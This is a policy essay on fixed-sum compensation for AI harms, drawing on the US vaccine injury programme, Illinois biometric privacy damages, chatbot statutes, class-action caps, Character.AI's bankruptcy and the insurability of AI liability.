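Congress created the vaccine injury programme in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits would cause shortages. The programme was meant to pay "quickly, easily, with certainty and generosity" (quoted in GAO, *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*). A tax on each dose, set at $0.75 per disease it prevents, funds the awards, and the fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025 (Rizek, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, 2025). Claimants file against the health secretary, government doctors review the medical records, and officials called special masters decide (Congressional Research Service, *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*, 2026). Awards cover medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. Claimants must generally use the programme before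 they can sue a manufacturer, but they may reject its judgment and go to court.

By August 2026 the programme had compensated 13,310 claims and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that helps to run it. Payments, including lawyers' fees, came to about $5.6 billion. Claimants have succeeded much more often recently. Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) counts 1,713 decided claims between June 2024 and November 2025, of which 85% ended in compensation.

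The programme is slow. The law sets a target of 240 days for a decision, but Insurance Journal's *Vaccine Claims System Slow to Compensate Injured* (2014) found that fewer than 7% of claims unrelated to autism had met it. Pearlman's figures show that settled claims took 945 days on average, and one took about ten years. England's whiplash portal, which is also slow, averaged about 250 days. Vaccine claims have increased by 62% in ten years, but the law still allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 claims were waiting in September 2025.

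Lawyers' fees and costs have also grown, from about 9% of the programme's payments in the 2016 financial year to 31% in 2025, according to HRSA. Their share rose partly because the average award fell from about $334,000 to $138,000, but the lawyers' bill also nearly tripled while the number of awards rose by only half. In 2025 it came to about $61,000 for every award paid, not counting the government's own lawyers, doctors and special masters. The programme also pays lawyers for losing claims that had a reasonable basis, which helps people with uncertain cases find a lawyer. An AI scheme that paid €5,000 per illness could not afford disputes that cost anything like this much.

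Most of the serious disputes are about who qualifies. Pearlman lists about 50 appeals by claimants that the Court of Federal Claims had decided. More than 40 were about entitlement, and only one was about the size of an award. The government conceded 592 of the 1,452 claims that succeeded in the same period. Most of the others ended in settlements, in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. Each side presumably allows for its chance of losing, so these settlements probably work like proportional payment without anyone having to state the odds.

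Claimants whose injuries are not on the Table must offer a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and evidence of suitable timing. Of the claims filed since 2006 and decided so far, the programme has compensated 86% of those for the flu vaccine but only 25% of those for the HPV vaccine. The extra proof required may help to explain the gap, since many HPV claims alleged conditions the Table does not list. Some HPV claimants also withdrew, and HRSA counts their claims as dismissed.

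The largest group of claims outside the Table came from more than 5,000 families who believed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Special masters heard test cases together and rejected them in 2009 and 2010. Children are often diagnosed with autism at the age when they receive many vaccines, so many families would see one follow the other by coincidence. Depression among chatbot users raises the same problem. A panel could use test cases to examine the general evidence once, but in the autism cases thousands of families waited years for the answer.

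The Table can also change for political reasons. The government added a shoulder injury caused by vaccination in 2017, issued a rule in January 2021 to remove it, and then withdrew that rule. The Congressional Research Service noted press speculation in 2026 that the health secretary might add autism. Before changing the Table, the government must allow public comment and consult an advisory commission that includes lawyers for injured people and for manufacturers. A list of AI harms would need similar protection from ministers and from the companies that fund the scheme.

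Who decides can matter as much as the list. Insurance Journal reported that 1,600 families had received more than $1.1 billion by the end of 2012 against the advice of the government's doctors. Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate programme, in which the health agency decides, claimants need stronger evidence, and no court reviews the result. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Differences between the vaccines and the claims explain some of the gap, but an AI scheme would still be safer if its assessors were independent of both the developers and the fund, and if claimants could appeal to a court. One assessor with access to the log could decide a claim like Lind's, while a claim for a relapse would also need a psychiatrist.

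## What happens when a fixed sum is owed to millions of people

If Meta had to pay each of 30 million users €1,500, the median German appeal award for its tracking, it would owe €45 billion, or most of a year's profit. At the same rate, the roughly 10,000 claims pending in Germany would cost it €15 million, one three-thousandth as much.

A schedule has to define what counts as one claim, and the law has to settle whether people claim individually or together. The United States has the most experience with both questions because many of its statutes allow statutory damages in class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

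### How Illinois counted fingerprints

Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt in 2007, and its customers feared that it would sell their fingerprints. Illinois legislators responded in 2008 with the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans or voiceprints. The law firm Mintz (2023) explains that a person "aggrieved" by a violation can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or actual damages if they are greater.

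For ten years few people used the law, because it was unclear whether claimants had to have suffered harm. Then the theme park company Six Flags took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without his mother's written consent. She sued, although nothing bad had come of it. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation itself was enough to sue. Cases rose from nine in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank.

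Many of these suits concerned employees who scanned their fingerprints at work, sometimes several times a day. In February 2023 the same court ruled in the case of Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager for the hamburger chain White Castle, that a new claim arose each time a company collected or passed on a person's biometric data, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a critic of the ruling. White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion to 9,500 employees. That is about $1.8 million each, or nearly 1,800 violations at $1,000. The court refused to reconsider. The majority said juries could award less and the legislature should deal with any excess, according to Claims Journal (2023).

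The White Castle ruling made the fixed sum optional. In 2022 a jury had found that the railway BNSF recklessly or intentionally broke the law 45,600 times, once for each driver it had fingerprinted, and the judge multiplied that number by $5,000 to reach $228 million. After the ruling, he ordered a new trial limited to damages, as *Biggest Illinois Decisions of 2023* (2023) reports. BNSF then settled for $75 million. A company could no longer work out what it owed from the statute, which is the main purpose of a schedule.

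In August 2024 the Illinois legislature amended the law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits one violation, and the person can recover once. At $1,000 each, White Castle's 9,500 employees could claim $9.5 million for the collection of their fingerprints. The company settled Cothron v. White Castle that year for about $9.4 million. Federal judges at first disagreed about whether the amendment applied to cases already under way.

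### What companies paid and what they changed

Facebook paid the best-known settlement. It had used face recognition to suggest names for people in photographs, and about 6.9 million Illinois users were entitled to claim. At $1,000 each, it would have owed $6.9 billion. A judge rejected a $550 million settlement as too small and approved one of $650 million in 2021. About 1.6 million people filed a claim and received roughly $400 each, while the others received nothing. The lawyers' fees came to $97.5 million, 15% of the fund.

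Clearview AI could not have paid anything like that. It had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-search service that it sells mainly to police forces. Under a settlement that a judge approved in March 2025, the people in the photographs share a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the valuation used in the case. They receive money only if the company is sold or listed on a stock exchange, or if the person who manages the settlement for the court chooses a share of its revenue instead. More than 20 state attorneys general objected. The arrangement is an odd result for a law meant to discourage such harm, because it gives the victims an interest in the growth of the business that harmed them.

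The law changed products. Facebook switched off face recognition in November 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion face templates, although it was also facing regulators elsewhere. Some companies kept products or features out of Illinois. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo there because it recognizes faces, and Google withheld a feature that matched selfies with paintings. A chatbot developer might similarly block names. These measures prevent violations, but users lose a service that many would have consented to.

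### Fixed sums that already reach AI harms

Legislators have continued to use statutory damages, and several of their laws and proposals apply to AI.

| Law or proposal | Amount | Who must pay | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | Operators of companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |
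| Federal robocall law | $500 per call, up to $1,500 if the caller acted knowingly | Callers who use an artificial voice without consent | In force; covers AI voices |
| DEFIANCE Act | $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment | People who knowingly make, share or solicit sexual deepfakes | Passed by the Senate, stalled in the House |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | $5,000 per violation of its data rules; $5,000 in total for its transparency rules | Chatbot providers | Model text for legislators |

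California's law requires chatbot operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Only people who suffered an injury because of a violation can sue, so the remedy is narrower than the one in Illinois. But courts could again face the question from the White Castle case, whether repeated violations count separately. If a teenager used an app for six hours a day for a year without ever seeing a reminder, the operator would owe $1,000 if all the missed reminders counted as one violation, and $730,000 if each counted separately.

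*People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill by Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), would require a notice every hour. Evidently to avoid this problem, it would limit each user to $5,000 for all missing notices together, or actual damages if those are greater. It has no similar limit on claims for misuse of data. A company that trained a model on a user's conversations without consent would owe $5,000 for each violation, and the bill does not define what counts as one. A violation would itself count as an injury, which settles the *Rosenbach* question in advance, and the amounts would rise each year with prices.

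The robocall law dates from 1991. In February 2024, weeks after voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the law. The law requires payment for the call itself, whatever the voice says, so people would receive nothing under it if a clone of their voice ruined their reputation.

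U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims claim their actual damages, including the defendant's profits, instead of the fixed sum. In November the bill was still waiting for a House vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. If the House does not vote before its December break, supporters will have to start again, according to the campaign group Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*. The bill covers people who act knowingly, so it would mostly reach the person who made or shared an image and would be much harder to use against the developer of a general image tool.

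None of the four would clearly pay Maria Lind, whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud, or the neighbour whose treatment for alcoholism a chatbot revealed. The two chatbot texts mainly protect users, and neither Lind nor the neighbour was a user.

### The argument against suits without injury

Goldberg and Hansen argue that only public officials should enforce rules on AI, and that private suits should be for people who have suffered an actual injury. When a fixed sum is available without proof of harm, lawyers look for technical breaches that affect many people. The possible total is then so large that companies settle weak cases rather than risk a trial. In one robocall case, a jury's findings led to $925 million in damages against the marketing company ViSalus, at $500 for each of about 1.85 million calls. An appeals court upheld the company's liability in 2022 but told the trial judge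 to consider whether such a large total violated the constitutional right to due process.

Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study of Illinois cases in which plaintiffs received $506 on average and their lawyers $11.5 million. The comparison is less telling than it looks because it sets one person's payment against the fee for representing a whole group. Payments of $506 to a group of 50,000 people would total about $25 million. The study came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and Goldberg and Hansen work for a law firm that defends companies.

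A stronger objection of theirs is that a class settlement usually ends the claims of everyone who does not opt out, including people who were badly hurt. Suppose lawyers settled a class action for $500 a user over missing notices in a companion app. The man with bipolar disorder, who relapsed after the app confirmed his delusions, might lose his right to a much larger sum because he ignored an email. A schedule should keep basic payments separate from claims for illness.

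American federal courts already require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages in federal court, but the other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the error. On that reasoning, Lind has a concrete injury because the letting agent read the accusation. State courts do not have to follow this rule, which is one reason so many Illinois cases could go ahead.

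Defenders of fixed sums reply that small harms would otherwise cost companies nothing. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote in 2004 that only "a lunatic or a fanatic" would sue over a small sum. If losing control of a fingerprint does $100 of harm to each of a million people, the total is $100 million, but no one will hire a lawyer to recover $100, and proving each person's injury would cost more than that.

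Goldberg and Hansen would leave such cases to regulators. They report that when California's attorney general sent companies notices to correct violations of the state's privacy law, 75% complied. These corrections help future users but do not compensate people for past violations, and a company that expects a warning before any penalty has little reason to comply until it gets one. But public enforcement can be severe: only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion, more than twice what Facebook's Illinois users and their lawyers received. A state that is willing to sue can evidently deter a company without class actions, but the people whose faces the company scanned do not receive the money.

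### Ways to limit the total

The table applies several rules to the 30 million users from the beginning of the section, with a tariff amount of €1,500.

| Rule | Developer pays | Each user receives |
|---|---|---|
| One claim for each day of a year's tracking | €16.4 trillion | €547,500 |
| One claim per person | €45 billion | €1,500 |
| A cap of €1 million on the total | €1 million | About 3 cents |
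| €1,500 for each of the first 10,000 people, €150 for each of the next 990,000 and €15 for each of the rest | €598.5 million | About €20, if they share equally |
| A fund of the same €598.5 million for the 1% who prove serious consequences | €598.5 million | €1,995 for 300,000 people, nothing for the rest |

Counting violations per person rather than per scan avoids absurd totals, but it also removes the incentive to stop. Once an employer in Illinois has unlawfully scanned a worker's finger, it owes that worker nothing more for repeating the scan daily for five years. Severity bands based on duration would restore part of the incentive without allowing a claim for every scan.

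American law already caps some total payouts. In a class action under the federal debt collection statute, members who cannot prove a loss share at most $500,000 or 1% of the debt collector's net worth, whichever is less. The European Parliament proposed a much stricter limit for AI in October 2020. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable, but they would have paid at most €1 million for significant immaterial harm, and only if it led to a verifiable economic loss. If one operation of a system harmed several people and their combined claims exceeded the limit, each would have received proportionally less. Lind lost no money, so she would have received nothing. The European Commission left these caps out of its 2022 AI liability proposal.

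A low cap on a developer's total liability does more harm to its incentive to take care than to victims' compensation. Once a developer has harmed enough people to reach the cap, it pays nothing extra for harming more, so it has no financial reason to contain a leak.

Reducing the sum per person as the group grows preserves some incentive for developers to be careful. An American court did something similar in a case about 3.2 million automated calls promoting a film. The judge cut the damages from $500 a call, or $1.6 billion in total, to $10 a call, or about $32 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduction in 2019. In the table, however, the developer would pay €1,500 for harming the first person and €15 for harming the last. A company with a huge user base would have less reason per user to be careful than a small one, although its mistakes do more damage.

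A fund avoids sending tiny payments to millions of people. Google paid $13 million to settle claims that its Street View cars had collected data from home wireless networks. The group covered by the settlement had about 60 million people, which worked out to about 22 cents each, so the money went mainly to organizations that work on privacy. Developers have the same incentive to prevent harm whoever receives the payment, as long as the amount is right. But victims get nothing directly, and may reasonably ask why an organization they did not choose should receive their compensation. Reserving the fund for people with serious consequences, as in the table, answers part of that complaint but requires somebody to assess 300,000 claims.

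The right choice depends on why the total is so large. If each user suffered €1,500 of harm, the total harm is €45 billion, and any reduction makes the victims bear part of the loss the developer caused. If €45 billion seems absurd, €1,500 probably overstates the harm to a typical user. At $330 a person, the lowest figure that Winegar and Sunstein's privacy survey supports for Meta's tracking, the total would be about $10 billion. Drafters should check a fixed sum against the total in this way, although a court hearing a single claim never has to.

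Collective claims also change the amount needed for deterrence. A tariff set high because few victims claim becomes far too high once a class action brings in all of them. In the fact check example, the developer without precautions would owe €40 million for €2 million of harm. A schedule that allows collective claims therefore needs a lower amount for them, close to the average harm. For claims under the GDPR, EU countries could not set compensation below the harm without a change in EU law.

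### When the developer cannot pay

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI and settled with several families over the deaths and injuries of teenagers, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. Character Technologies reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

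Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy, and the company would probably have failed without them. It told the court that its high costs, together with possible liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators, had left it unable to fund the business. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. In the first eight months of 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

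A schedule could have collected little from Character.ai, judging by the bids for its assets in bankruptcy. The winning bidder for the platform offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and certain other assets, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part of the platform bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

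*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the platform has more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. If 1% of the account holders had each been entitled to $5,000, the company would have owed them $1.05 billion. The two bids total about $52 million, which would cover about five cents of each dollar owed, even if no other creditor took a share.

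Suppose next that the company had $75 million and knew of a safeguard that would halve the number of victims. The amount owed would fall from $1.05 billion to $525 million, but the company would lose its $75 million either way, so it would have no financial reason to spend even $1 million on the safeguard. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Raising the tariff amount makes it worse, because the company becomes unable to pay in full after harming fewer people.

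Money can also leave a company before victims file claims. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology, and both Character.AI founders went back to work at Google. Much of the payment went to Character.AI's shareholders. If developers had been required to pay for harm as it occurred, through insurance premiums or contributions to a fund, some of that money would have been available to victims.

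The buyer would not take over the old claims. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A sale on those terms generally leaves claimants to share whatever it raises. The assets include users' conversations, and Pay By Touch's customers had feared a similar sale of their fingerprints. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have opposed the sale, arguing that the company had promised not to sell users' data. The company replies that the buyer will run the platform, not trade in data, and that no accounts of users under 18 will be transferred. The model chatbot bill bans the sale of chat logs, so under it such a sale could create a new debt of $5,000 to each user, which a bankrupt seller could not pay.

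A legislature could require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance before they offer a companion chatbot to the public. It could also put injured users ahead of other creditors, which would lead lenders to ask about safety before they lend. Both rules would keep some small firms out of the market, which may be acceptable for a product that can worsen a mental illness.

### Whether fixed sums make AI harms insurable

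An insurer has to estimate how many claims a policy will produce and how large they will be. A fixed schedule sets the size of each claim. If a developer's model makes 80 harmful false statements a year, every victim claims, and each receives €10,000, the expected cost is €800,000 a year. The insurer can charge that amount plus its expenses, and it can test the model to check the estimate. Without a schedule, it would also have to guess what judges might award.

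In Illinois, fixing the sum per violation did not make total liability predictable for insurers. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court ruled that an insurer had to defend a tanning salon accused of passing a customer's fingerprint to an outside company, because the salon's ordinary business policy covered privacy violations. Insurers responded by excluding biometric claims from their policies. They knew the sum per violation, but not how many violations a court would count.

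Insurers have begun to do the same with AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted wording that excludes almost any claim connected with AI from several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. One of them removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", the part of a business policy that normally pays for libel and privacy claims. A small company whose chatbot defamed somebody like Lind could therefore be uninsured. Specialist insurers have started to sell separate cover for AI errors, so the exclusions may shift some of the risk to policies priced for it.

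Insurers worry most about many losses happening at the same time. Car crashes are largely independent, so an insurer with a million drivers can predict its yearly bill quite accurately. But a fault in one widely used model can harm the customers of thousands of companies in the same week. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a leak exposes a million people, and the tariff is €500 per person. The expected cost is €5 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay €500 million at once. If keeping that capital available costs 8% a year, or €40 million, the premium will be at least €45 million, nine times the expected cost.

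A cap of €50 million per incident would cut that premium to about €4.5 million and leave each victim with €50. Alternatively, the insurer could cover the first €50 million and a public fund the rest, as in the nuclear treaties. The fund would have to charge developers according to how many people their systems could harm at once, or taxpayers would be insuring the largest companies for free.
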